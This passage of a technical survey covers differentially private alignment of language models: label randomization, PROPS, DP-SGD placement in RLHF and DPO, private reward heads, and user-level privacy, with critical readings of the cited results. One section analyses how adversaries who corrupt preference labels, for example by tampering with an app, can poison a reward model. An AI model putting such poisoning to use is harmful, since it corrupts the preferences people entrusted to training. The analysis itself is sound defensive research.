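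The test set has 2,313 pairs, so the sampling error of each win rate is about 0.01 if the judge saw them all. The results at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.5 are therefore too close to the starting model to show that training on private labels improved it. Only ε = 2 shows a clear gain. This is unsurprising in theory, because privacy reduces the effective sample size. Wu and colleagues treat n private labels as equivalent to ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))² · n ordinary ones. For their data, that is about 97 labels at ε = 0.1, 2,300 at ε = 0.5 and 22,500 at ε = 2. Jiang and colleagues had four times as many pairs, so their runs at ε = 0.5 had the equivalent of nearly 10,000 labels.

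The ten-point gap between ε = 2 and DPO doesn't isolate the effect of privacy, because DPO is a different algorithm and Wu and colleagues report no run of their own pipeline with the true labels. Randomized response at ε = 2 has about the same effect as discarding 42% of the labels, which seems unlikely to explain ten points by itself. Much of the gap may come from the reward model and the short PPO run, which produced 8,000 answers of at most 64 tokens each.

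The starting model may also weaken the privacy guarantee. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 38,821 preferred answers, exactly the number of training pairs. If these are the same records, the model had learned from the true labels before randomized response began, which is the leak that Jiang and colleagues describe.

Their theory does add to the earlier rates. When the objective includes the KL penalty, the loss in quality is of order 1/((e^ε − 1)²·n), and they prove that no method can improve on this dependence on ε and n. The loss falls faster than the error in the reward because the objective is almost flat near the best policy, so an error in the reward lowers quality only in proportion to its square.

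### Letting the model supply some of the labels

At small ε, a partly trained model's predictions may match people's preferences more often than the randomized labels do. *PROPS* (Teku, Tian and colleagues, 2025) builds a method on this idea. The two-stage version works as follows.

1. Flip all the labels by randomized response and split the records into two halves.

2. Train a first model on one half with DPO.

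3. Have this model choose the better answer for every record in the other half. It needs only the prompts and answers, which the method treats as public, so this step costs no privacy.

4. Combine the model's choice with the reported label for each record, and continue training on the result.

The combination is a weighted vote. A source with error rate γ gets the weight log((1 − γ)/γ), so a more reliable source counts for more. The coin's error rate is simply q. The model's error rate γ_M is unknown, but the developer can work it out from μ, the share of records on which the two sources disagree:

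γ_M = (μ − q) / (1 − 2q).

At ε = 0.5, for example, randomized response flips 38% of labels. If the model disagrees with 45% of the reported labels, its error rate against the true labels is about 30%, so it is more accurate than the reports.

Because there are only two votes, the one with the larger weight decides the label whenever they disagree. The weights are the same for every record, so unless the model does worse than chance, the second stage trains either entirely on the model's choices or entirely on the reported labels. If it trains on the model's choices, the people's labels from the second half serve only to estimate the model's error rate.

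The coin flips produce independent errors that cancel out over many records, but a model tends to make the same mistake on similar questions, and training on its choices reinforces that mistake. The error bound of Teku and colleagues assumes that the model's errors are also independent flips. They checked the estimated error rate against the true labels and found it close, but the average can be accurate even if the errors cluster.

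The model's predictions help only if they are correct more often than the randomized labels, which are correct 52.5% of the time at ε = 0.1, 62% at ε = 0.5 and 73% at ε = 1. The non-private models that Jiang and colleagues trained on the HH data agreed with 62% to 66% of held-out labels. On such data, a model trained on randomized labels is unlikely to be more accurate than those labels at ε = 1. At very small ε, the first model may have learned too little to help.

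Teku and colleagues compared the two-stage method with uncorrected randomized response on models of up to 1 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as judge. They report a "win-tie rate", which appears to count ties in favour of PROPS, so two equally good methods would both score above 50%. In another comparison in the paper, 9% to 18% of results were ties. The table shows the range over three models.

| ε | AlpacaEval | Truthy-DPO |
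|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46.8–55.4% | 61.6–72.2% |
| 0.5 | 64.8–86.2% | 56.0–71.2% |
| 1 | 59.4–84.4% | 46.4–63.4% |

PROPS usually performs better, but how much better depends heavily on the data set and model. Teku and colleagues' "2.5x higher win-rates" are from the best cases. They also report up to three times the win rate of DP-SGD, but DP-SGD protects the text as well as the label. Adding a third stage made the results worse at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1 and slightly better at ε = 2.

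Jiang and colleagues object that the PROPS pipeline first fine-tunes on part of the training data without privacy, which breaks the guarantee for those labels. Teku and colleagues did not test PROPS against the corrected loss, and Jiang and colleagues did not test PrivDPO against PROPS, so the comparison that would matter most to a developer is missing. Until someone runs it, the corrected loss looks like the better default because it is simpler and uses every label.

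### Labels that are also wrong for other reasons

The correction removes only the errors that the coin introduced. People also misclick, and some may send false labels on purpose to steer the model. Zhou and colleagues study an adversary who sees all the records and can set the labels of up to a fraction α of them. They find that the damage depends on whether the adversary sets the labels before or after the randomization.

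Suppose the false labels enter first and the device then randomizes them like any others. If the data cover all the features well, the bound on the error contains a term proportional to α, plus the usual privacy term that shrinks as 1/√n. If the adversary changes the labels after the randomization, the first term becomes

α · (e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1).

Neither version of this term shrinks with more data. The extra factor comes from the correction. At ε = 1, the corrected loss treats the two labels as 1.58 and −0.58, so changing a report from one to the other moves the total by 2.16. Changing a true label before the coin toss moves the total by only 1 on average, because the coin toss weakens the effect of the change by the same factor by which the correction enlarges it. Corrupting 5% of the reports at ε = 1 is therefore as harmful as corrupting about 11% of the original choices. At ε = 0.1,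 the factor is 20, and the bound is no longer useful when 5% of the reports are corrupted.

In a deployed system, a careless user is an example of the milder case, and someone who modifies the app to skip the coin toss and send chosen labels is an example of the worse one. Strong local privacy makes a reward model easier to poison because the developer cannot catch such tampering by comparing a report with the true label, which local privacy hides.

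Zhou and colleagues prove only upper bounds on the error, so the size of the gap between the two orders is not fully settled. They believe the extra factor is unavoidable when the data cover the features well, and suspect that its square root might be enough otherwise. They also report the same difference between the two orders in experiments with GPT-2 Large. With central privacy, the developer adds the noise after collecting the labels. Corruption can therefore come only before the noise, as *SquareχPO* (2025) notes, so the more damaging order does not arise.

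## Hiding the whole record: where in the training pipeline to add the noise

Flipping labels protects only the tenant's choice. To protect her letter too, a developer has to train with DP-SGD or a similar method wherever her record enters the pipeline. In RLHF, private data can enter during supervised fine-tuning on example answers, reward model training, and policy tuning with PPO. In DPO, it enters only once but acts directly on the policy. Researchers have tried adding noise at every stage of RLHF, during DPO, and only during reward model training. A developer can also use the privacy budget to generate synthetic records, then train on those as usual.

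### More parameters, more noise

DP-SGD adds independent noise to every coordinate of the gradient, so the length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters. With a clipping length of 1, a noise multiplier of 1 and a batch of 256 records, the noise has a standard deviation of 1/256 per coordinate after division by the batch size, so its length is about √p/256 for p parameters. The average of the clipped gradients, the useful part of the update, can't be longer than 1.

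| Trained parameters | Length of the noise |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.18 |
| 102,400 | 1.25 |
| 1 million | 3.9 |
| 1 billion | 124 |

These lengths describe a single step. Over 100 steps, gradients that point in the same direction add up to 100 times their length, while the random noise adds up to only 10 times its own. But for the same ε, more steps also require a larger noise multiplier, which cancels much of that gain. Noise is also harmless in directions where the loss barely changes, so a high parameter count suggests a problem but doesn't guarantee one. Larger batches help. With 4,096 records per batch and the same multiplier, the noise for a million parameters has a length of only 0.24, though the multiplier has to rise somewhat to keep the same ε, because each record is used in a larger share of the steps.

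Memory is another reason to train fewer parameters. DP-SGD has to clip each record's gradient separately, and Jiang and colleagues point out that in a model with more than 30 billion parameters, one record's gradient takes over 100 GB. Large training systems also spread gradients across many GPUs, so no single machine holds the complete gradient for one record. Most private training therefore freezes the language model and trains a small set of added parameters, such as a linear layer that reads the model's final output, or the small matrices that low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds to some of the frozen layers.

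### Noise at every stage

*Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Inan and colleagues, 2023) presents the first private version of the full RLHF pipeline. It splits the private data into three separate parts and uses DP-SGD with LoRA at each stage. (The lead author, Fan Wu, is not the Yulian Wu who led the work on PPKL-RLHF.)

1. Fine-tune the language model on prompts with reference answers.

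2. Start the reward model as a copy of the fine-tuned model and train it on preference records.

3. Tune the policy with PPO, using the private reward model and a further set of private prompts.

Each stage has a budget of (ε, δ), and so does the whole pipeline if no person contributes to more than one part. If the tenant's data appeared in all three parts, stages with ε = 1 would give her a weaker guarantee of ε = 3 by simple addition. A better composition theorem could tighten that total, but the developer would still have to decide how to divide a fixed budget among the stages. Wu and colleagues chose the simpler case because they wanted to show that private alignment was possible at all.

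Adding noise only during PPO, the last stage, is not enough to hide a preference record, even if only the final policy is released. The noise in PPO is just large enough to hide one prompt, which appears in a small random share of the batches. A preference record influences the reward model, which scores every answer in every batch. If the reward model were trained without noise, one preference record could therefore affect every step of PPO, and the privacy calculation for DP-SGD would not cover it. If the reward model is trained privately, PPO can use its scores with no further privacy loss for the preference records, because this use is post-processing.

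Wu and colleagues change PPO itself so that it makes only one pass over each batch of sampled answers. An ordinary implementation makes several, four by default in the software they used. DP-SGD gets much of its privacy from drawing a fresh random batch for each step, so repeated passes over one batch would complicate the privacy accounting. They also increase the batch from 256 prompts to 4,096, and the smaller groups used for each update from 16 to 256, which keeps the number of updates similar. Using a single pass does not appear to lower the reward. In a test with GPT-2 at ε = 4, one, two and four passes gave average rewards of 2.74, 2.72 and 2.73, and eight gave 2.64.

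The easier of their two tasks was continuing film reviews in a positive tone. A public sentiment classifier supplied the reward, so this test used neither preference records nor a private reward model. GPT-2 Medium scored −0.28 before training, 2.39 at ε = 1, 2.93 at ε = 4 and 3.45 without privacy. GPT-2 Large reached only 0.71 at ε = 1, but 3.20 at ε = 4, close to its non-private score of 3.32. Wu and colleagues had tuned the settings at ε = 4, which may explain the larger model's poor result at ε = 1. Part of the remaining gap between private and non-private scores comes from splitting the data, because the private runs used half the reviews in each stage and the non-private runs used all of them in both.

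The other task, summarising Reddit posts, used the whole pipeline, with 100,000 posts for fine-tuning, 179,000 human comparisons for the reward model and 200,000 posts for PPO. The table gives the average reward before and after PPO.

| Model | ε = 1, before | ε = 1, after | ε = 4, before | ε = 4, after | No privacy, before | No privacy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 1.53 |
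| GPT-2 Medium | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 1.76 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 1.06 | 0.54 | 1.49 |

At ε = 1, all three models performed worse after private PPO than after fine-tuning alone. At ε = 4, they performed better, but the gain was only 20% of the non-private gain for GPT-2, 25% for GPT-2 Medium and 57% for GPT-2 Large. Privacy reduced performance much less in fine-tuning than in the stages that learn from preferences.

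The comparison probably exaggerates the loss, because a non-private reward model scored all the summaries and the non-private policies had been trained to maximise that same model's scores. Limited computing power also restricted private PPO to one pass through the posts, compared with 100 passes in the film review task. On the other hand, Wu and colleagues set δ to one divided by the number of records, which gives a weaker guarantee than is usually advised, though they expect that a smaller δ would raise ε only slightly.

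The scores also vary in ways that privacy can't explain. GPT-2 Large scored highest at ε = 2, with 1.14, and fell to 0.93 at ε = 8, where there was less noise. The results also don't show which stage lowered the scores, because no run combines a private reward model with ordinary PPO. That run would matter to any developer whose PPO prompts are public, since they don't need to add noise in that last stage.

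### Noise in DPO

DPO looks like a good fit for differential privacy because it has a single stage that uses every preference record, so the developer doesn't have to split the data or the budget. But DPO trains the policy itself. Its update for one record points in the direction

β · (1 − σ(z)) · [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)],

where z is the gap between the rewards that the policy implies for the two answers, and ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. Cho and Sun point out that ∇log π equals ∇π/π, and that π can be arbitrarily close to zero. Their conclusion is that nothing in the formula limits the gradient's length, so private training has to clip it, possibly for many records.

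In a language model, though, long answers are more likely to cause large gradients than improbable ones. These models turn scores into probabilities with a softmax function, under which ∇π shrinks along with π, and this offsets the division by π. The gradient of one token's log-probability with respect to the scores is never longer than √2. But the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the gradient for a 200-token answer can be 200 times as long as for a single token. The layers between the trained parameters and the scores can lengthen the gradient further, and nobody has a useful limit on how much. The practical conclusion is the same as Cho and Sun's.

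Clipping discards differences in gradient length, which DPO relies on to give mistakes more weight. Suppose the policy ranks one pair wrongly by a gap of 2 and another correctly by the same gap. The factor (1 − σ(z)) is 0.88 for the wrong pair and 0.12 for the right one, so ordinary DPO gives the wrong pair more weight. If both gradients are longer than the clipping length, DP-SGD shortens them to the same length, and the two pairs count equally. PPO has the same problem. Its objective has its own clipping step, but that step limits how much the training rewards a change in an answer's probability, not the gradient of a single record.

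Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, try to improve private DPO and PPO by replacing plain gradient steps with a private form of the AdamW optimizer. AdamW scales each parameter's step using a running estimate of how large its gradients usually are. Privacy noise inflates that estimate, so they subtract the noise's known contribution. They test this on GPT-2 and two larger models, using a public reward model to score answers to 300 prompts. The table shows the results for private DPO on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

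| Optimizer | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-AdamW | 1.60 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| DP-SGD | 1.52 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.60 | 1.65 |

Chen and colleagues claim an improvement of up to 15% over earlier methods for ε between 2 and 5. But AdamW beats plain gradient steps by 14% even without privacy, so most of the gain comes from using AdamW rather than from how the method handles noise.

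There are good reasons to doubt another implication of the table, that privacy does not lower scores when ε is 3 or more. A procedure with ε = 0 (and a negligible δ) can learn nothing from the data, yet every model in the paper scores higher at ε = 0 than at ε = 1. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower scores at ε = 1 to overwhelming noise, but the noise at ε = 0 should be even greater.

The algorithm as written also differs from DP-SGD by clipping the average gradient of the whole batch, not the gradient of each record, so one record can move the clipped average by up to twice the clipping length C. Hiding a change that large takes noise of order C in every coordinate, with no division by the batch size. If the developer trains all 8 billion parameters with a noise multiplier of 1, the noise is about 90,000 times as long as the clipped gradient, and the model could hardly learn anything.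 If the code added much less noise, the stated ε would not hold.

The paper also gives two incompatible accounts of how it calculates ε. In one passage, ε is the sum of the privacy loss over three epochs, because the batch sampling method rules out the moments accountant. According to another, the experiments used the moments accountant. Until someone reproduces these results with a clear privacy guarantee, they are weak evidence of how much performance DPO loses when it is trained privately.

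### Noise only in the reward model

Cho and Sun add noise only where the preference records first enter RLHF. They train one private reward model on all the records and never use the records again. The developer then doesn't have to split the data or add noise while training the policy.

Their reward model is also very small. It is a linear reward θ · φ(x,y), in which a frozen language model supplies the features φ(x,y) and training changes only the weights θ. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss for one record is then

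−(1 − σ(g)) · [φ(x,y_w) − φ(x,y_l)],

where g is the reward gap in favour of the preferred answer. For the tenant's two letters, with rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, the first factor is 0.27. It is always between 0 and 1. If no feature vector is longer than L, the difference between two of them is at most 2L long, and so is the gradient.

A developer who sets the clipping length to 2L therefore never has to shorten a gradient. This removes the bias from clipping and leaves only the noise. The developer can easily enforce the limit by rescaling every feature vector to a fixed length. With L = 0.5, the clipping length is 1 and the first table's figures apply, so the noise has a length of 0.18 for 2,048 features. The loss is also convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

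The limit may be loose, though. Two answers to the same question often have similar features, which makes typical gradients much shorter than 2L, but the noise is still scaled to 2L. A fixed feature vector also restricts what the reward model can learn. If the language model's features don't separate a tactful letter from an indiscreet one, the reward model can't learn to prefer the tactful one.

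Cho and Sun use best-of-N selection to produce an answer. The reference policy writes N candidates, the private reward model scores them, and the assistant returns the one with the highest score. The whole procedure keeps the original (ε, δ) because the candidates come from a public model and the selection uses only the private reward model. The developer can also collect candidates from several public models. If the reference policy has learned from private conversations, however, the reward model's guarantee doesn't cover what that policy repeats from them.

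Cho and Sun illustrate best-of-N with a user who asks for a businessman's phone number. The selected answer was an invented number with 2 or 4 candidates and a refusal with 8, 16 or 32. Best-of-N can only choose among answers that the reference policy produces, and small sets may not contain a good one. The assistant also has to write N answers every time someone asks a question. A developer could avoid this by running PPO against the private reward model with public prompts, which is also post-processing.

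### What the error bound leaves out

Cho and Sun prove a limit on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one, measured by the RLHF objective with its KL penalty. With η = 1/β, d features and n preference records, the shortfall is at most of order

ηd/n + ηd/(n²ε²),

ignoring constants and logarithms. The left-hand term is the ordinary error from having limited data, and the right-hand one is the cost of privacy. The bound applies to the exact solution of the RLHF objective and not to best-of-N selection.

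They also prove a lower bound. For ε up to 1 and enough data, any private method has a worst-case shortfall of at least order

max{ d/n, min[ 1/(nε), d/(n²ε²) ] },

with η held fixed. The proof considers two possible worlds that differ only in which answer people prefer in one rare situation. A private method can't react strongly to the few records that reveal the difference, so it must do badly in at least one of the worlds.

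In the upper bound, the privacy term is smaller than the ordinary error once the number of records, n, exceeds 1/ε², and Cho and Sun conclude that privacy becomes negligible beyond that point. This threshold would be remarkably low, at 100 records for ε = 0.1 and one record for ε = 1.

The conclusion depends on treating another quantity as constant. Their proof assumes that the features of two answers to the same prompt differ to some extent in every direction, and λ measures how much they differ in the direction where they vary least. Formally, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′), for two answers drawn from the reference policy. The d eigenvalues of that matrix add up to the average squared length of the difference, which is at most 4L². The smallest eigenvalue can't exceed the average, so

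λ ≤ 4L²/d.

With features of bounded length, λ therefore has to shrink as the number of features grows. This changes the privacy term. Cho and Sun build on a 2014 result by Bassily, Smith and Thakurta for private training on strongly convex losses, which gives an error of order

(2L)² · d / (μ·n²·ε²).

Here μ, the curvature of the loss, is proportional to λ. Substituting the largest possible λ cancels L and adds a factor of d, so the privacy term is at least of order ηd²/(n²ε²). The ordinary error is ηd/n, so the privacy term becomes negligible only when n exceeds about d/ε².

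| ε | Records needed by the 1/ε² rule | Records needed by the d/ε² rule, d = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,048 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8,192 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 204,800 |

Even the last column is optimistic, because it assumes that the features vary equally in every direction. The features of real language models tend to vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes λ smaller. The curvature also depends on the largest reward gap the model can express. If rewards range from −3 to 3, the curvature is about 100 times smaller than it would be if all rewards were close to zero.

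The theorem requires n ≥ (32L²/λ) · log(d/ρ) records, where ρ is the allowed probability of failure. Because of the limit on λ, this is at least 8d · log(d/ρ), which is about 174,000 records for 2,048 features and ρ = 0.05. Cho and Sun used 32,000 records in their test on a language model, so the theorem doesn't apply to that test.

The claim that the method is rate-optimal, meaning that no private method can have an error of a smaller order, also relies on a constant λ. When privacy accounts for most of the error, the paper shows that the two bounds match if n lies between d/ε and 1/ε². Such an n exists only if ε is below 1/d, which is about 0.0005 for 2,048 features and smaller than anyone uses to train language models.

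The paper's simulations support a more cautious reading. With 7 features, 1,000 records and η = 1, the average shortfall was about 0.043 at ε = 1 and 0.020 at ε = 2. The data set was 1,000 times larger than the 1/ε² rule requires at ε = 1, yet doubling ε still roughly halved the shortfall. The d/ε² rule would require only 7 records, so the constants clearly matter too. The results still fit the claim that the error added by privacy falls faster than the ordinary error as data grows. How much data is enough depends on the features, and a developer would have to find out by experiment.

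### How the private reward model performed

The simulations also compare the three ways of adding noise. "Private RLHF" here means training a private reward model on half the records and using a simplified form of PPO, which learns from the recorded answers, to train a private policy on the other half. The table shows the average shortfall with 1,000 records, ε = 1 and 7 features.

| η | Reward model only | Private RLHF | Private DPO |
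|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.024 | 0.059 | 0.270 |
| 1 | 0.043 | worse than the other two | 0.043 |
| 2 | 0.070 | not stated | 0.093 |

Adding noise only to the reward model helps most when η is small, meaning the KL penalty is strong. The best policy is then close to the reference policy, so there is little to gain and a noisy policy update can easily do harm. At η = 0.5, private RLHF did slightly worse than the reference policy, while private DPO's shortfall was 4.8 times the reference policy's. The advantage disappears at η = 1. At η = 2 with only 100 records, private DPO had a shortfall of 0.176, against 0.323 for private RLHF, because a large η amplifies errors in the reward.

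For the test on a language model, Cho and Sun used Gemma-2B-IT, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They trained on 32,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH data and tested on another 8,000, with δ = 0.00001. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Method | What is scored | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model | Reward accuracy | 58.93% | 59.44% | 59.69% |
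| Private RLHF | Share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability | 53.02% | 52.85% | 52.82% |
| Private DPO | Same as private RLHF | 51.86% | 51.92% | 51.99% |

The private reward model has clearly learned something, since guessing would score 50%. Its lead of six to eight points over the other methods is harder to interpret, because the methods are scored by different quantities. Cho and Sun call the score for the two policies a "win rate", but they computed it by checking which recorded answer had the higher total probability under the policy, not by having a judge compare generated answers. Every additional token lowers that probability, so the score favours short answers regardless of what people prefer. It also reflects which answers the reference policy already made likely, as much as any preference training. The usual way to measure a DPO policy's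 preference is to divide each answer's probability by its probability under the reference policy, which removes most of both effects.

The paper doesn't report Gemma's score before preference training, so it's unclear how much of the 52% to 53% came from the reference policy. Both policies' scores barely changed between ε = 0.5 and ε = 2, which suggests that private training had little effect on the policies. They may still have learned some preferences that this measure doesn't detect.

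The methods also trained different numbers of parameters: 2,049 for the reward model and 102,400 for the policies, which used LoRA. With batches of 64 records and a noise multiplier of 1, the noise has length 0.7 for the reward model and 5 for the policies, against a clipped gradient of at most 1. Wu and colleagues used batches of 4,096 for their private reward model, so a better-tuned private policy might do considerably better. Cho and Sun acknowledge that they did not match the parameter counts, and argue that each method should run in its natural form. That is reasonable for choosing between complete recipes, but it doesn't show how much of the lead comes from moving the noise and how much from training fewer parameters.

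It is also unclear whether the gradients in this test stayed within the clipping length, as they should in theory. In the simulations, Cho and Sun clipped at the calculated limit 2L. For Gemma, they used a clipping length of 1 for every method and mention no rescaling of the features. A vector of 2,048 features with an average size of 1 has a length of about 45, so if Gemma's features are close to that size, DP-SGD would have shortened many of the gradients.

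The table has no non-private row, so it can't show how much privacy reduced accuracy. Accuracy rose by less than a point when ε went from 0.5 to 2, about as much as it varied between runs. Cho and Sun take this as a sign that the frozen features, not the noise, limit accuracy. That is plausible, and training the same 2,049 parameters without noise would test it directly.

Beyond the single phone number example, nobody has yet measured the quality of the answers that best-of-N selects with this reward model. Even so, when only the preference records are private, adding noise to a small reward head is the most sensible design to try first. It uses all the records in one private step, its gradients have a known limit, and a developer can improve the policy afterwards without using more of the privacy budget. If the fine-tuning examples or the PPO prompts are also private, those stages need their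 own noise, as in Wu and colleagues' pipeline.

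## Protecting a person who contributes many records

Record-level privacy protects a person less with each record she contributes. The tenant, for example, contributed five versions of her letter, all about the same hospital stay. A person's records often share features, so protecting each one separately may not protect the person (*Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, 2025). Ganesh and Charles (2025) warn in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that attackers may learn something about a user who contributes many examples even when they can't learn about any one of them.

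Contributions also tend to be very uneven. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a dataset of Enron emails in which the median sender had 2 emails, the average was 13.2 and the maximum was 5,049. The same record-level ε would give the most prolific sender a much weaker guarantee than the median sender.

### How the guarantee weakens with k records

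Suppose two data sets differ in k records. Changing one record at a time turns one data set into the other, and every change costs a factor of e^ε and an extra δ. For two records, the bound becomes

P ≤ e^ε · (e^ε · P″ + δ) + δ = e^(2ε) · P″ + δ · (1 + e^ε),

where P and P″ are the probabilities of the same outcome before and after both changes. Continuing to k records gives a geometric series, and the result is the group privacy rule. A procedure that is (ε, δ)-private for one record is

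(kε, δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1))-private

for any k records together. The table applies the rule to a record-level guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001.

| Records from one person | ε for the person | δ for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.000086 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 20 | above 1 |

A δ above 1 means that the rule guarantees nothing.

For DP-SGD, the generic rule is far too pessimistic because it allows for all k records landing in the same batch. If each batch contains 1% of the data, a person with ten records is absent from 90% of the batches, has one record in 9% of them, and has two or more in fewer than one in 200. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact guarantee from this distribution. With δ held fixed, the resulting ε grows almost in proportion to k, whereas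 under the generic rule it grows exponentially. Like the moments accountant, this analysis tightens the guarantee without changing the training run.

The unit that differential privacy protects can be smaller than a single record, and so smaller than what the person wants to hide. *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which people rank several answers and only a noisy list of the better ones is released. Its ε covers moving one answer to another place in one ranking. With eight answers and a list of four, reversing the whole ranking can change the probability of a given list by a factor of up to e^(4ε), so the guarantee for the complete ranking is 4ε. For a person who ranks the answers to ten prompts, it is 40ε.

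### Why flipping every label fails

Randomized response can protect all of a person's labels if it divides the privacy budget among them, giving each of m labels ε/m. At ε = 3 and m = 50, each label gets 0.06, and the device reports it unchanged with probability 0.515. The table shows how little information is left, assuming 1,800 people and using a formula from Yulian Wu and colleagues to convert private labels into an equivalent number of true ones.

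| Labels per person | Chance of keeping a label | Labels in total | Equivalent true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% | 1,800 | 1,475 |
| 5 | 64.6% | 9,000 | 764 |
| 10 | 57.4% | 18,000 | 399 |
| 20 | 53.7% | 36,000 | 202 |
| 50 | 51.5% | 90,000 | 81 |

A developer who collected 50 labels from each person would do better to throw away 49 of them before adding noise.

Zhang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a linear reward model with d features and n people. When m is large, their bound on the error in the weights is of order

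d·√m / (ε·√n).

Quadrupling the number of labels per person should halve the error, since there is four times as much data. Here it doubles the bound.

Part of this failure comes from insisting on δ = 0. Zhang and colleagues hold randomized response to that standard but give their own method δ = 0.00001. With the same δ, the device could use ε = 0.1 for each of the 50 labels instead of 0.06, because nearly all the coin flips would have to come out the same way for the reports to reveal more than a total of ε = 3 allows. That raises the equivalent number of true labels from 81 to about 225, and for large m the error then levels off instead of growing. *Learning with User-Level Privacy* (2021) similarly finds that, in other learning problems, standard noise or the group privacy rule leaves a privacy error that does not depend on m. The extra labels still don't reduce the error, so one label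 per person remains the better choice.

The remaining methods avoid this problem by combining each person's records, or limiting how many each person contributes, and then adding noise centrally. Unlike randomized response, they therefore need a trusted party to hold the true labels.

### Capping each person's contribution

In the simplest central method, the developer chooses a cap k, keeps at most k records from each person, and discards the rest. The developer then runs ordinary DP-SGD on the remaining records, with enough noise to hide the combined effect of any k records.

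A low cap on records per person discards data, while a high cap requires more noise to protect the few people who reach it. Chua and colleagues measured this trade-off by fine-tuning GPT-2 on the Enron emails and calculating perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts held-out text better. At ε = 1, a cap of 5 gave a perplexity of 34.3, compared with 35.7 for a cap of 2 and 35.2 for a cap of 10. At ε = 8, when the noise mattered less, the cap of 10 was best, at 28.5.

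Trying many caps on private data would use up privacy budget. Charles and colleagues suggest setting the cap at the median number of records per person, which worked well at every ε they tried. The median also comes from private data, but they note that existing private algorithms can approximate it well. The best caps were about 128 records on Stack Overflow and 16 on a news dataset in which each website counted as a user. The Stack Overflow data contains 135.8 million examples from 342,477 users, so a cap of 128 discards more than two thirds of it.

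Results can also depend on which records the developer keeps. On the Enron emails, keeping each sender's longest emails worked slightly better than keeping a random selection. Nobody has tested this rule on preference data, where a long prompt might be more informative but might also contain more about the person.

Any user-level guarantee requires the developer to know which records come from the same person. Someone with separate accounts at home and work counts as two people.

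### One gradient per person

User-wise DP-SGD changes what the algorithm clips. Each step works as follows.

1. Draw a random batch of people.

2. For each person, pick up to k of their records, calculate the gradients and average them.

3. Clip this average to a maximum length C.

4. Add up the clipped averages, add noise in proportion to C and take the step, as in ordinary DP-SGD.

Nobody can move the sum by more than C, whether they contributed one record or 5,049. The privacy calculation is the same as for ordinary DP-SGD, with people in place of records. The developer doesn't have to discard any records permanently, since each step can pick different ones from the same person. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) uses the same procedure on Enron emails to learn how to weight public data sets.

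Averaging a person's gradients can also reduce the noise. Suppose the tenant's five records each have a gradient of length 1. Their average has length 1 if the gradients all point the same way, but only about 0.45 if they point in unrelated directions. In the second case, the developer can cut the clipping threshold C, and with it the noise, by more than half. User-wise DP-SGD therefore gains most when each person's records are varied, and little when they are nearly identical, such as five similar comparisons of the same letter.

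For a fixed amount of computing, adding people usually helps more than taking more records from each person. In a Stack Overflow test at ε = 4, Charles and colleagues found that increasing the batch to 512 people before taking a second record from anyone worked best. *Learning with User-Level Privacy* shows in theory that new users are worth strictly more than new records from existing users, however much users differ. A company planning to collect 10,000 comparisons should therefore ask 10,000 people for one each rather than 1,000 people for ten.

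At modest scale, user-wise DP-SGD has shown only a small advantage over capping. In Chua and colleagues' final comparison on the Enron emails, it lowered perplexity by between 0.03 and 0.20 relative to capping. Training privately made a much larger difference, since perplexity at ε = 8 was 28.3 with user-wise DP-SGD and 18.6 without privacy. On book summaries, capping did slightly better at ε = 8.

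Charles and colleagues used a larger model, with 350 million parameters, and found user-wise DP-SGD at least as good as capping in every Stack Overflow setting. The advantage was largest with small ε and large amounts of computing. They also reported the clearest gains at small ε for the news articles, but Ganesh and Charles later listed strong privacy (small ε) among the cases where capping did better. In both accounts, user-wise DP-SGD needs plenty of computing to have a clear advantage.

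The ε values in these tests are approximate. Both teams calculated them as if each batch were drawn independently at random, but they actually shuffled the data and went through it in order, which can give weaker privacy. Charles and colleagues consider this approximation acceptable for comparing algorithms but not for stating a guarantee on sensitive data.

These experiments also trained models to predict text rather than people's choices. The ranking of the methods may carry over to reward models, but the size of the losses probably won't. A small reward head has far fewer parameters for the noise to disturb, and a preference label contains much less information than a page of text.

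### Scaling the noise to how much people agree

User-wise DP-SGD adds noise in proportion to C even if everybody's gradient is nearly the same. Zhang and colleagues designed AUP-RLHF to exploit this similarity. It trains a linear reward model with Asi and Liu's gradient procedure for user-level privacy. The developer chooses a distance τ within which most people's gradients should lie.

1. Draw a batch of people and average each person's gradients, as in user-wise DP-SGD.

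2. For each person, count how many people in the batch have a gradient within τ of theirs. Average these counts, add noise, and check whether the result reaches about four fifths of the batch size. If it doesn't, stop training.

3. Count again with a distance of 2τ. Remove anyone who is close to fewer than half of the batch and keep anyone who is close to at least two thirds. Between these limits, keep people at random, with a probability that rises with their count.

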